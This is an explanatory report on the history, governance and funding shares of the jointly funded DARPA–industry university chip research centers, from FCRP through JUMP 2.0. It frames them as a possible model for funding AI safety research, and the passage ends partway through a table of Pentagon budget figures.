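# University chip research centers funded jointly by DARPA and industry (FCRP, STARnet, JUMP) and their use as a model for AI safety funding

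## The four programs and how one followed another

Since 1998, US chip companies and the Department of Defense have jointly paid for networks of university research centers in microelectronics. There have been four programs: the Focus Center Research Program (FCRP) in 1998, the Semiconductor Technology Advanced Research Network (STARnet) in 2013, the Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP) in 2018 and JUMP 2.0 in 2023. Each center is a team of professors and students from several universities, led by one of those universities, that works on one theme for about five years. The companies that fund the centers are often competitors, and they share access to the results. Governments and AI companies now face a similar choice about whether to jointly fund AI safety research in universities, and on what terms.

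### The organizations, the research and the roadmap

The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) is a nonprofit consortium in Durham, North Carolina, through which chip companies have pooled money for university research since 1982. Its staff define, fund and manage the research on the members' behalf. When it launched JUMP 2.0, SRC said members get research results, intellectual property and experienced students, whom they might recruit. By 2004 it had put more than half a billion dollars into universities, according to Business Wire's *Semiconductor Industry Expands Multi-Million Dollar University Research* (2004). SRC also runs programs outside the joint centers.

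The Microelectronics Advanced Research Corporation (MARCO), a not-for-profit subsidiary of SRC, administers the joint centers. It exists to serve the participants in these programs. MARCO takes direction from a Governing Council, which also picks the winning centers, according to SRC's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021), the call for proposals for the latest program. SRC and its partners planned to run JUMP 2.0 under the same solicitation, contracting and reporting rules as FCRP, STARnet and JUMP.

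The main government partner is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency for high-risk research. DARPA's program managers pay universities and companies to do the work, and the agency has no laboratories of its own. In the early years, the government funded the centers through a Pentagon budget line called Government/Industry Co-sponsorship of University Research (GICUR). JUMP and JUMP 2.0 are part of the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a larger group of DARPA programs that began in 2017.

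The partners mostly fund precompetitive research, whose results rivals are willing to share because it comes before their products. For example, as circuits got faster, the time signals took to travel between them increasingly limited the speed of the whole chip. The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) described this problem in its account of the early centers. Every chipmaker had it. A university finding on whether light or radio waves could replace copper wires would help all of them decide what to try, but each would still have to design its own chips and work out its own manufacturing. US chip firms spent $14 billion on research and development in 2003, mostly on products and manufacturing processes, according to Business Wire. The whole FCRP budget for fiscal 2004, including government money, was $29 million, or about 0.2 percent of that.

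The companies also shared a list of problems, the industry roadmap, which was a published schedule of the technical requirements that future generations of chips would have to meet. It was first called the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) and later the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). FCRP worked on the difficult, long-range problems on that list, and its wiring center aimed to meet or beat the roadmap's projections. The ITRS ended in July 2016, according to the timeline in *JUMP 2.0 Overview*, which SRC's chief executive, Todd Younkin (2023), presented to a DARPA audience. In October 2020, SRC published its own plan, the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors. JUMP 2.0 takes its main subjects from that plan and from DARPA's initiative.

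### From FCRP to JUMP 2.0

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of US chipmakers, announced FCRP after proposals that went back to 1996. Salisbury reported in *Stanford plays major role in $60 million semiconductor research project* that six national centers would share $60 million a year, and that SIA expected more than $500 million to reach universities through the program.

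The program began with two centers. The University of California, Berkeley, led a group of ten universities on "design and test", the software engineers use to create a chip and the methods for checking that the finished chip works. The Georgia Institute of Technology led six universities on interconnect, the wiring. Both contracts ran through 2001. Accounts differ slightly on the starting year. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor Industry Forms Unique Partnership with Government and Universities* (2013) dates the program's launch to 1997, while the National Research Council and Business Wire date the first two centers to 1998.

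Two more centers followed in 2001. The one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on materials and devices. Its task was to shrink CMOS, the standard silicon transistor technology, as far as possible and to explore technologies that could be combined with it, such as carbon nanotubes. The one at Carnegie Mellon University worked on circuit design. A fifth center, on nanoscale materials, opened in 2004 under the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with ten partner universities. The older centers were growing too, and Georgia Tech's had expanded from six universities to thirteen.

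FCRP's funding nonetheless stayed well below the 1998 plan. In fiscal 2004, five centers shared $29 million, less than half the yearly sum SIA had first announced. That comes to about $5.8 million per center, compared with the planned $10 million.

STARnet replaced FCRP in January 2013 with six new centers. The Semiconductor Industry Association described it as a five-year, $194 million program for 145 professors and 400 graduate students at 39 universities. The eight participating companies were Applied Materials, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, Micron, Raytheon, Texas Instruments and United Technologies.

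The new program was created because shrinking transistors no longer brought the gains it once had. Each reduction in size had made chips faster, cheaper and less power-hungry, but heat and power use were now limiting these improvements. DARPA (2013) argued that industry would keep shrinking transistors anyway, so universities should look beyond that approach. Three of the centers worked on unfamiliar materials and devices: FAME at UCLA on nanostructured materials, C-SPIN at the University of Minnesota on devices that use the spin of electrons, and LEAST at Notre Dame on very low-power electronics. SONIC, at the University of Illinois, studied computing that tolerates some errors, and C-FAR, at the University of Michigan, studied highly parallel computers made with existing chip technology. Berkeley's TerraSwarm worked on applications that run across a whole city.

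The centers were formally separate but drew their researchers from many of the same universities. Berkeley, for example, led TerraSwarm and had researchers in four of the other five centers.

Preparations for JUMP began in 2016, and the search for proposals took up 2017. Six centers, with researchers from more than 30 universities, started on January 1, 2018. DARPA's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program* (2018) put the cost at about $200 million over five years, of which the companies would pay the larger part. JUMP had two kinds of center. Four were "vertical", which meant that they aimed at a complete system for some application:

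- C-BRIC, on brain-inspired computing for autonomous machines (Purdue University, with researchers from nine universities)
- ComSenTer, on very high-frequency wireless communication and sensing (University of California, Santa Barbara, ten universities)
- CONIX, on computing inside the network that links devices to the cloud (Carnegie Mellon, seven universities)
- CRISP, on merging memory with processing (University of Virginia, nine universities)

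The two "horizontal" centers each developed a discipline used in many systems. ADA, at the University of Michigan, worked on cheaper and simpler ways to design computing hardware. ASCENT, at Notre Dame, worked on devices, materials and the packaging that joins chips together.

DARPA named eleven companies: Analog Devices, ARM, EMD Performance Materials, IBM, Intel, Lockheed Martin, Micron, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Samsung and TSMC. Only IBM, Intel, Micron and Raytheon had also been on the STARnet list. Applied Materials, GlobalFoundries, Texas Instruments and United Technologies were missing, though DARPA offered the names as examples and there may have been others. The new names included foreign companies, among them ARM from Britain, Samsung from South Korea and TSMC from Taiwan. In 2004 the program's sponsors had described it as an effort to keep the American industry in front, but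 it now took money from some of that industry's strongest foreign competitors and suppliers.

JUMP centers could add projects after they started. SRC's *Semiconductor Research Corporation Releases $26 Million in New Research Funds* covers 24 projects at 14 universities, which joined the six existing centers within the first year. SRC then called for more projects to start in January 2021 (SRC 2020). Younkin later put JUMP's total at $208 million, so much of the $26 million was probably part of the sum DARPA had already announced.

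JUMP 2.0 took a year to set up. SRC published the call on December 22, 2021, chose the centers in August 2022 and started them on January 1, 2023. There are seven this time, one for each theme in the call, and DARPA (2023) lists them with their lead universities:

- CoCoSys, on AI systems and architectures (Georgia Tech)
- CogniSense, on sensors with built-in intelligence (Georgia Tech)
- CUbiC, on communications (Columbia University)
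- ACE, on distributed computing (University of Illinois)
- PRISM, on memory and storage (University of California, San Diego)
- CHIMES, on combining different kinds of chip in one package (Penn State)
- SUPREME, on energy-efficient materials and devices (Cornell University)

Sources disagree on the cost. Younkin gives $245 million, while the NNCI, a network of university nanotechnology facilities, reported $230 million. SRC's call allowed for $5 million to $7 million per center per year, depending on progress and available funds. Seven centers at the top of that range would cost $245 million over five years, so Younkin's figure may be the maximum rather than the amount the partners had already committed.

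| Program | Years | Centers | Lead universities | Total budget | Member companies | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRP | 1998–2013 | 2 in 1998, 4 in 2001, 5 in 2004 | Berkeley, Georgia Tech, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, UCLA | $29M in fiscal 2004 (plan in 1998: $60M a year) | Companies on the SIA board; some equipment and materials suppliers | Business Wire; Salisbury |
| STARnet | 2013–2017 | 6 | Michigan, Minnesota, UCLA, Notre Dame, Illinois, Berkeley | $194M announced; $202M in SRC's later count | Applied Materials, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, Micron, Raytheon, Texas Instruments, United Technologies | Semiconductor Industry Association; Younkin |
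| JUMP | 2018–2022 | 6 | Purdue, UC Santa Barbara, Carnegie Mellon, Virginia, Michigan, Notre Dame | About $200M announced; $208M in SRC's later count | Analog Devices, ARM, EMD, IBM, Intel, Lockheed Martin, Micron, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Samsung, TSMC, possibly others | DARPA; Younkin |
| JUMP 2.0 | 2023–2027 (planned) | 7 | Georgia Tech (two centers), Columbia, Illinois, UC San Diego, Penn State, Cornell | $245M, or $230M by another account | More than a dozen chip and defense companies | DARPA; Younkin; NNCI |

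Most of the budget increase from STARnet to JUMP 2.0 paid for the seventh center. By Younkin's totals, each center had about $6.7 million a year under STARnet, $6.9 million under JUMP and $7 million under JUMP 2.0. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the money for one center has bought less research each time.

Lead universities have changed quickly. UCLA and Berkeley led centers under both FCRP and STARnet, and Michigan and Notre Dame did so under both STARnet and JUMP, but no university that led a JUMP center leads a JUMP 2.0 center. There is more continuity than this suggests, because researchers can stay on in centers led by other universities. Purdue led a center under JUMP but not under JUMP 2.0, yet its faculty took leadership positions in two of the new centers, according to Purdue University's *Purdue Engineering to play key role in two new SRC JUMP 2.0 centers*. Research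 subjects also carry over. CRISP and PRISM, led by different universities, both work on memory that can process data.

### One center in detail

TerraSwarm, the Berkeley center under STARnet, had nine universities: Berkeley, the California Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego, Illinois, Michigan, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Texas at Dallas and the University of Washington. The researchers studied software that runs across large numbers of shared devices spread through a city. They worked with two cases, an ordinary day and a disaster such as an earthquake or a terrorist attack.

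TerraSwarm's size can only be estimated from program totals. STARnet's $194 million, spread evenly over six centers and five years, averages about $6.5 million a year per center. An average center would have had about 24 professors and 67 graduate students, or about $270,000 a year and two or three students per professor. TerraSwarm was one of the smaller teams by number of universities (C-FAR had fifteen), so its actual figures may have been lower.

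The JUMP 2.0 call shows most clearly how a center divides up its work. SRC recommended at most four sub-themes per center, with about five research tasks in each. A center with twenty tasks and a budget of $5 million to $7 million a year would have $250,000 to $350,000 a year for each task. That is close to the amount per professor under STARnet, so a task is roughly the work of one professor's group with a few students.

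Besides doing research, a center must hold an annual review and topical workshops, file patents in promising areas, and help the companies meet and hire its students. Its researchers also meet with liaisons, who follow individual tasks for the sponsors. Four of the seven JUMP 2.0 centers build systems, and each had to name a measurable goal for the end of the program. CUbiC's goal is a wireless link from local devices to the cloud that carries more than 10 terabits per second and uses less than a trillionth of a joule per bit. The other three track their progress against a set of benchmarks. Each of the seven also has a DARPA program manager as a mentor, who attends the yearly reviews and looks for ideas that could become DARPA programs.

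### Where JUMP 2.0 stands in late 2026

JUMP 2.0 is in its fourth year. The awards began in January 2023 and can run for up to five years, until the end of 2027. The call also set a checkpoint at two and a half years, in mid-2025, when the sponsors could redirect work inside the centers without reopening the competition.

The latest figures come from a mirror copy of SRC's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0* page, dated February 19, 2026, which lists 200 current projects at 48 universities, with 160 faculty members, 307 liaisons and 1,007 "research scholars". The program started 52 projects in the first weeks of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. A burst of new projects would be expected after a mid-program redirection, though SRC did not explain the figures.

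The increase from the 603 students Younkin counted in 2023 to 1,007 scholars may not reflect rapid growth, because SRC defines a research scholar broadly. The term covers anyone from an associate's-degree student to a postdoc who takes part in SRC's research or training programs, including people who graduated within the past two years, whether or not they receive money from SRC. The 400 graduate students whom STARnet supported in 2013 are a different and narrower group.

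The companies that have joined or left are harder to identify. DARPA's *JUMP 2.0* program page mentions "more than a dozen companies" from the chip and defense industries but names none. SRC's overall membership is better documented. The journalist Mark LaPedus lists AMD, Analog Devices, ASM International, EMD, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, MediaTek, Micron, NXP, Samsung, Siemens EDA, SK Hynix, Texas Instruments, Tokyo Electron and TSMC, among others. But a company can belong to SRC without funding JUMP 2.0, so this list doesn't show which companies sponsor the program. None of the defense contractors in JUMP appear on the list.

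Federal budget documents are also inconclusive. For fiscal 2026, DARPA requested $360.5 million in a new budget line for basic research, which includes work it used to fund under other headings. The summary in HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, an entry in a database of defense spending, does not mention JUMP 2.0, but that doesn't show whether the program's funding was cut or continued.

SRC did lose a different federal award. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) awarded $285 million to SMART USA, an institute that SRC set up to develop "digital twins", virtual models of chips and of the machines that make them. NIST terminated the award later that year. Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled* reported that, according to an institute spokesperson, the government had said SMART USA met all its performance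 targets. In a letter to NIST, members of Congress Lofgren and Stevens (2025) called the agency's decisions arbitrary and noted that the institute had already attracted more than 100 partners. SMART USA was separate from JUMP 2.0, and its money came from another department. Still, the award was larger than JUMP 2.0's entire five-year budget, and its loss shows that a federal partner can leave an SRC program early.

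SRC has meanwhile started a separate, much smaller program, the Semiconductor and Packaging Advanced Research Consortium (SPARC). It began with 21 projects and a little over $13 million, about a twentieth of JUMP 2.0's total. One of its first awards gave $4.05 million over three years to a team of five universities, according to Purdue University's *Purdue leads a team of five universities to receive $4.05 million* (2026). SPARC's terms also differ. JUMP 2.0 funds only US universities, whereas Tel Aviv University's *2027 SPARC Solicitation for SRC Projects Program* advertises SPARC's next round to the university's own researchers.

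As of early October 2026, neither SRC nor DARPA appears to have announced a successor to JUMP 2.0. This is weak evidence that none is planned, because the call for JUMP 2.0 came out only 53 weeks before its centers opened. On the same schedule, a call for centers opening in January 2028 would come out in December 2026. Recruiting the companies takes longer. For JUMP it started about two years ahead, so if a fifth program is to follow without a gap, talks with its sponsors are probably already under way.

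## What industry and DARPA each wanted from joint university centers in 1996

FCRP grew out of discussions in the Semiconductor Technology Council, which Congress created to advise the Secretary of Defense on chip research. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon official in charge of acquisition and technology, and Craig Barrett, then chief operating officer of Intel, co-chaired the Council. A later slide presentation, *The International Semiconductor Roadmap*, lists both men among the people behind FCRP. The Council first met in November 1994 and issued its first annual report in September 1996. The report's chapter on universities includes two proposals for jointly funded centers, one from industry and one from DARPA, along with the Council's own recommendation.

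Industry and DARPA both wanted to put more money into universities and share the cost, but they wanted different kinds of research. Industry wanted universities to take over the work between basic science and manufacturing that corporate laboratories were giving up. DARPA wanted them to look for options that companies had not yet planned for.

### The research that companies had stopped paying for

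Chip engineers measured time in technology generations. Each generation was a set of manufacturing processes, known by the narrowest line it could print on a chip, and a new one arrived about every three years. The Council labeled the generation in production G, the next one G+1, and so on. It used these labels to express a project's time horizon, the expected time from the research to its first use in a product.

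Companies spent very little on anything later than G+1. The Council estimated the split by applying one typical chip company's budget proportions to the $5.9 billion the industry spent on research and development in 1995. By that estimate, companies spent $3.4 billion on G, $2.4 billion on G+1 and about $0.3 billion on more distant work. They put about $30 million into SRC that year, so roughly a tenth of their long-term money already went through the consortium.

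Government support was also uncertain. Federal agencies paid for about a tenth of US semiconductor research and development, and the Pentagon expected its budgets to fall. Sematech, a manufacturing research consortium that chip companies and the Pentagon had jointly funded since 1987, was about to become fully private. It had also been paying SRC about $10 million a year, half of it from DARPA's grant, to run university centers, and it planned to stop after fiscal 1997. SRC's members changed their dues to make up the loss.

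The people who compiled the industry's roadmap estimated that industry was spending about $180 million a year on research that applied directly to the roadmap, and the government about $150 million. They estimated that meeting the roadmap's requirements would take about $450 million more. At least $150 million of that additional work suited universities, but the Council thought they had the capacity for only about $50 million of it. Most universities struggled to afford modern chipmaking equipment, which the industry replaced every three years, and many researchers relied mainly on computer simulations.

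Many of the people who worked on the $450 million estimate came from companies and universities that stood to benefit from more research money. The Council said it was unclear whether the gap threatened the industry. The four members of its task force on university funding came from Applied Materials, Intel, AT&T Bell Laboratories and the California Institute of Technology, with none from the government.

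There is better evidence that corporate laboratories were in decline. In 2003 the National Research Council found that many of the large laboratories behind major advances, such as the transistor, had closed or substantially changed their research strategies. Company grants to universities did not fill the gap. According to SSTI's *Microelectronics Research Centers Selected*, written for people who work on technology-based economic development, industry funding of university research did little to encourage longer projects.

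### Industry's proposal

A working group sponsored by the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed a network of up to six "focus centers", each matched to one area of the roadmap and costing about $10 million a year. The centers would work toward the roadmap's deadlines for getting new technology into factories. They would mainly look for the solutions needed two generations ahead, and would also start groundwork for the generation after that.

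This was applied research with a deadline, and the group's other terms suited that purpose. Each center's operating plan would cover the transfer of results from the university into a company's development work. Company staff would help, and a postdoctoral researcher could agree to take a project with them to a job in industry. The research would be largely precompetitive, but a center could accept contracts from suppliers for competitive projects if these helped it meet its goals. The group liked the low labor costs of students and postdocs but didn't want the centers to depend entirely on thesis projects, because some of the work might need a different schedule.

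The working group also wanted industry to lead the network and to protect its finances from changes in federal technology policy. It suggested that four groups share the cost:

- chip manufacturers, 50 percent
- suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, 20 percent
- government agencies, 20 percent
- other companies, such as those that design chips but have no factories, 10 percent

With all six centers running, the government would pay $12 million of the $60 million annual cost. If it withdrew, the network would lose little more than the cost of one center. The group had good reason to plan for a withdrawal, because Pentagon budgets were falling and SRC was about to lose the DARPA money that reached its university centers through Sematech.

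### DARPA's proposal

DARPA agreed that universities had become the main place for long-term research, but it wanted them to look further ahead and work on obstacles to products three generations, or 5 to 10 years, away. Suitable subjects included "dual-use" technologies, which have both military and civilian customers, and technologies on the Defense Department's critical list. Government and industry would fund and manage the centers jointly. Only universities and other academic institutions could receive the money.

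DARPA accepted that most of the research should follow the roadmap, but it wanted at least 20 percent of the funding to go to work that the roadmap did not specify or that lay beyond it, "to avoid surprises and encourage innovation". In a $60 million program, that would be at least $12 million a year. The roadmap recorded what companies already expected to need, so a program that followed it completely would have little to offer if the expected technology failed.

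The partners would not need to agree on which projects to fund. DARPA expected them to disagree about any technical approach and thought it more useful to give the industry additional options. If one company thought a new kind of transistor was promising and seven others thought it was hopeless, a program that required agreement would reject the project, even though the industry might later need it as an alternative.

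DARPA also insisted on "new" money, meaning funders could not take it from other semiconductor research. Without this condition, a company could have cut its SRC dues by whatever it paid into the centers, and universities would have gained nothing.

DARPA suggested a few highly respected people from the field as managers. Each member company would give guidance through someone senior, such as its director of research or chief technology officer. DARPA hoped this would prevent micromanagement, such as engineers trying to get a university team to solve an urgent problem in that year's product.

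DARPA would consider only projects that had possible payoffs more than five years away and were independent of any specific product or proprietary process. The agency was already setting a similar limit in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto chips, where it planned to leave all work within five or six years of production to the companies. Chip sales were growing quickly, and DARPA thought the industry could pay for its own near-term research.

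A five-year minimum at the start does not keep a project long-term, because work that began far from production may get close to it. DARPA therefore wanted managers to keep sorting the projects, and it supplied a chart for this. The vertical axis showed a project's quality and the horizontal axis its time horizon, from G to G+4. Each part of the chart had its own instruction:

| | Short time horizon | Long time horizon |
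|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | Transition the technology; fund it by a different means | Keep it: this is the "desired operating space" |
| **Low quality** | Terminate the project and redirect the funds | Fix the project, or terminate it and redirect the funds |

For example, a center might be developing a new insulating material for chip wiring. If the material is nine years from use and the research is good, the center continues the project. If the research is going badly, the managers may try to repair the project before they give up on it. But if the project is weak and the material could reach factories in two years, they would stop it without trying to repair it and spend the money elsewhere.

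The hardest case is a good project that is nearly ready. On DARPA's chart, it too has to leave the center, either for a company's own development work or for another source of funds. Members would probably be most reluctant to lose this project, since they could use its results soonest. But keeping every such project would gradually use up the center's money for long-term research.

The chart works only if the managers agree on a project's time horizon, and the Council doubted they would. It called the classification "a perception issue". Federal research managers considered industry's programs incremental and very applied, while industry managers considered the same programs too risky to pursue alone. DARPA might therefore remove a project as too close to the market when a member company still considered it long-term.

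### How far apart the two sides were

Industry and DARPA had fairly similar time horizons. At three years per generation, industry's main target was about six years away and its secondary target about nine, both within DARPA's range of 5 to 10 years. DARPA emphasized technology three generations away, or about nine years, one generation further out than industry's main target.

This conversion counts from the start of the current generation. If that generation has already been in production for two years, the technology two generations ahead is due in four years, less than DARPA's five-year minimum. DARPA could therefore have removed some of the work that industry wanted most.

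Even so, the two sides disagreed more about how to run the program. Industry's working group organized the centers around the roadmap's subjects and deadlines, while DARPA wanted at least a fifth of the money to be free of both. The roadmap was an industry consensus, and DARPA did not want to depend on consensus. In its lithography program, the agency's principle was to be "informed of, but not controlled by" the roadmap. The working group also wanted industry to lead the network, whereas DARPA wanted joint management. Industry's plan also let centers do competitive work for a supplier, which DARPA's ban on projects tied to specific products would probably have excluded.

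These rules could affect the research more than the stated horizon does. Two programs that both promise results in eight years can still choose very different projects. If one judges its projects by roadmap deadlines, its managers have a reason to prefer work with an obvious use, which is often closer to production.

### The Council's recommendation

The Council recommended a joint fund that would grow to at least $60 million a year over three years. Industry would pay 60 percent ($36 million) and the government 40 percent ($24 million), double the government share that industry's working group had suggested. The companies' $36 million would have exceeded everything they gave SRC in 1995.

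The total matched industry's plan for six centers at $10 million each. It also came close to the roughly $50 million of additional work that the Council thought universities could handle. But the Council wanted looser research networks and individual professors to compete with centers for the money, so that the program would support different kinds of researchers and approaches.

The Council mostly sided with DARPA on the content of the research. It wanted research with effects "well beyond 5 years", lean management and regular reviews. It warned against specifying the work too closely or tying it to manufacturing targets, because either could shorten the time horizon. It also kept the reserve for work outside the roadmap, but recommended "about 20 percent" where DARPA had asked for "at least 20 percent".

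In addition to that reserve for unconventional research, the Council recommended that DARPA build up a separate program on devices and manufacturing methods off or beyond the roadmap, similar in size to its lithography program. DARPA could then pursue ideas the companies disliked without having to persuade the companies to support them in the joint centers.

The Council was less clear about how much the fund would add. In one place it said the money would increase university funding by more than 50 percent, and in another it said the money would double the existing investment. Both can be true only if universities were then receiving about $60 million a year for semiconductor research.

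### What FCRP took from each proposal

The government soon offered less than the Council had recommended. *Key Legislators Back Federal R&D Support* (Munro, 1997) reported that by March 1997, White House officials were proposing to pay 25 percent of the program's cost. The program would start at $8 million and reach $60 million in its fifth year. The government would then pay $15 million a year, $9 million less than under the Council's plan but only $3 million more than industry's working group had suggested.

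The split announced in 1998 was also close to the working group's. Tech Monitor reported that SIA's member companies would pay half, equipment and materials suppliers a quarter and the Defense Department a quarter. The new split dropped the separate 10 percent share for other companies and raised the suppliers' and government's shares by 5 percentage points each.

Industry also came up with the layout of the centers. SSTI's *New Microelectronics Program Being Planned* describes the same set, with each center covering one main area of the roadmap. Industry would also run the program, through MARCO. Salisbury reports that Barrett, by then Intel's chief executive, called it "the centerpiece of our new long-range plan".

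DARPA got joint selection of the centers. The early plan was for MARCO to issue the calls for proposals, but DARPA issued the first two, and its program managers reviewed the proposals together with industry. DARPA's contact for the new centers was Dan Radack, who had worked on the Council's 1996 report as the main author while employed by a contractor. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001) later described the arrangement in terms very close to DARPA's proposal, referring to a jointly formed pool of money, shared management and long-term research.

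| FCRP as planned or announced by 1998 | Closest match in 1996 |
|---|---|
| Up to six centers at about $10 million a year each | Industry's proposal |
| One center for each main roadmap area | Industry's proposal |
| Chip companies pay half, the government a quarter | Industry's proposal |
| A subsidiary of SRC manages the program | Industry's proposal |
| Industry and DARPA review proposals together | DARPA's proposal |
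| $60 million a year for new research activities | DARPA's "new money" rule |
| Scientists from companies work in the centers | Both proposals |
| Several universities in each center | The Council's research networks |

FCRP did not adopt everything DARPA had suggested. The agency had thought reviewers might give credit for matching funds from states and universities, but FCRP did not require universities to contribute. The announcements also do not include a 20 percent reserve, a five-year minimum or DARPA's rule on consensus. The managers may have applied such rules without publishing them.

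The centers at least started with distant problems. Keutzer and Newton wrote in *The MARCO/DARPA Gigascale Silicon Research Center* (1999) that the Berkeley-led center would address challenges expected in 8 to 12 years, somewhat later than DARPA had asked for.

There is less evidence of work outside the roadmap. UC Santa Cruz's *UCSC to participate in research center on chip design* (1998) describes exploratory research on silicon chips to address gaps and barriers that the industry expected, which fits the roadmap well. In its 2001 budget sheet, however, the Department of Defense said the wiring research would include unconventional manufacturing processes "beyond present vision". The program's plans therefore included some of the unconventional work DARPA wanted, though the department did not say how much of the budget that work would receive.

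## Who paid, and what a funding share bought

Under the 1998 plan for FCRP, companies would pay three-quarters of the cost and the Defense Department a quarter. Under JUMP, twenty years later, companies paid about 60 percent and DARPA about 40 percent. The yearly budget had grown since FCRP's early years, and most of the growth appears to have come from the government. The companies were paying roughly the same dollar amount as in 2004.

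### Share, leverage and additionality

A funding share is the fraction of a program's budget paid by one class of funder, such as the government or the chipmakers. Leverage is the total budget of the program a funder gets access to, divided by what that funder pays. For a whole class, leverage is the inverse of its share, so a government that pays 25 percent gets access to $4 of research for each dollar it spends, and one that pays 40 percent gets $2.50. A single company has much higher leverage than its class because it pays only a fraction of the class's share.

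Additionality is the part of the research that nobody would have done without the program. It can be low even when leverage is high. Suppose a company gives $2 million a year to professors of its own choosing, and then joins a $40 million joint program with dues of $2 million. Its leverage is 20 to 1 whether or not it keeps up the old grants. Universities gain $2 million if it keeps them up, but nothing if it cancels them to pay the dues.

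Canceling the grants could still change what the professors work on. If the old grants paid for small improvements to current products and the joint program pays for work on transistors a decade away, some of the research would not otherwise have been done, even though total funding does not increase.

Adding up the leverage of different funders also makes no sense, because it counts the same program more than once. DARPA and the companies can each count the other's money as a return on their own.

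The word has another meaning in the call for JUMP 2.0, where SRC asked each team to explain how "leveraged funding" would help its center. There it seems to mean money the researchers could bring from other sources, which is not part of any funder's share.

### How the shares changed

The 1998 split applied to a budget that never materialized, and reports at the time gave different figures for its expected size. SSTI expected up to $600 million over ten years, or $60 million a year. Tech Monitor expected $100 million a year, with $60 million for the six centers and $40 million for MARCO. The higher figure is probably a mistake, since it would have given MARCO, the administrator, two-thirds as much money as the six centers combined. Even the $60 million was conditional, because the sponsors planned to review the first two centers after two years before settling the number of centers and the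 amounts.

In fiscal 2004, the five centers had $29 million, and the Pentagon's budget line for them held $6.5 million, or 22 percent. This is a rough estimate of the government's actual share, which was higher if DARPA also contributed from its own budget.

The figures for STARnet are firmer. DARPA put industry's share at 60 percent and its own at 40 percent in *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), part of its annual budget request to Congress. Nicholas, in *MARCO to Continue Support for DARPA's Multi-University Research Network Devt Program*, reported that MARCO had received a $15.5 million contract modification for STARnet's fifth and last year. The program cost about $40 million a year, so this estimate supports DARPA's figure, putting its share at about 39 percent.

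For JUMP, DARPA announced the same split, about 40 percent from the agency and 60 percent from the companies. On a budget of $40 million a year, that is about $16 million and $24 million.

Neither DARPA nor SRC appears to have published a split for JUMP 2.0, so the shares here are estimates. The seven centers cost $5 million to $7 million each per year, or $35 million to $49 million in total. If DARPA still pays $18 million a year, the amount it budgeted for both STARnet and JUMP, its share is between 37 and 51 percent. The lower end is more likely, because the two reported totals for JUMP 2.0 come to $46 million and $49 million a year, which would put DARPA's share at 37 to 39 percent.

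| Program | Companies' share | Government's share | Program dollars per government dollar | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRP, 1998 plan | 75% (chipmakers 50%, suppliers 25%) | 25% | 4.0 | SSTI; Tech Monitor |
| FCRP, fiscal 2004 | About 78% | About 22% | 4.5 | Estimate: $6.5M of $29M, if the Pentagon's budget line held all the government's money |
| STARnet | 60% | 40% | 2.5 | DARPA |
| JUMP | About 60% | About 40% | 2.5 | DARPA |
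| JUMP 2.0 | 49–63% | 37–51% | 1.9–2.7 | Estimate: $18M of $35M–$49M, if DARPA's payment stayed the same |

The government's leverage therefore fell from $3 of industry money per federal dollar under the 1998 plan to $1.50 under STARnet and JUMP.

The companies' share may also include some public money. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, three of the companies in JUMP, do much of their business with the Pentagon. If they recovered any of their dues through the prices of their government contracts, the public paid more than 40 percent.

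### The Pentagon's budget line

GICUR, the Pentagon budget line that paid the government's share of the early centers' funding, was usually between $6 million and $10 million a year, but it was much less stable than that range suggests.

In fiscal 2000, the Department of Defense had $6.1 million in this budget line. The money went to the chip centers and to a separate project that built mathematical models of how failures spread through complex networks, such as battlefield communications or a ship's electrical power. The department did not say how much each received. Two centers at their full planned size of $10 million each would have needed $5 million from the government at a 25 percent share, so the line could have covered that share with about $1 million left over.

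In June 2001, as the program was growing from two centers to four, the Department of Defense halved its planned request for fiscal 2002, from $6.8 million to $3.4 million. Congress instead appropriated $10.2 million, which came to $9.2 million after reductions. The department then asked for only $3.5 million for fiscal 2003 and planned no funding after that.

The budget line continued anyway, with $6.5 million in fiscal 2004. The Department of Defense requested nothing for fiscal 2005, but Congress added $7 million, according to the department's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005). The department also announced there that the program would move to DARPA in fiscal 2006 and that GICUR would end.

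GICUR's budget was largest in fiscal 2006, at $9.6 million, all of it for the five chip centers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2007) lists two additions by Congress for fiscal 2007: $8 million for the centers and $1.2 million for biological and nanoscale electronics, for which the office had not yet received a proposal. The $1.2 million eventually went to Florida International University, according to the *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008). The centers' $8 million came to about $7.5 million after reductions.

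From fiscal 2008, GICUR had little to do with chip centers. Congress filled it with earmarks, money it directs to particular projects. The four for that year included a nanotechnology initiative at Shaw University and the New York Structural Biology Center. By fiscal 2010, the line was paying for research on cooling electrical equipment to very low temperatures and held money for solar energy. Congress had also put in $800,000 for a prostate cancer outreach project, which the Pentagon passed on to the Army's medical command. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) states that the office had requested no money for GICUR for fiscal 2010 or later years, and had made no request since fiscal 2004.

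| Fiscal year | GICUR total | Use of the money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $6.1M | Chip centers and research on complex networks | Department of Defense |
| 2001 | $6.7M | Semiconductor research | Department of Defense |
| 2002 | $9.2M | Four chip centers; the department had asked for $3.4M | Department of Defense |
| 2003 | $3.5M (request) | Chip centers | Department of Defense |
| 2004 | $6.5M | Five chip centers | Department of Defense |
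| 2005 | $6.8M | Five chip centers; the department had asked for nothing | Department of Defense |
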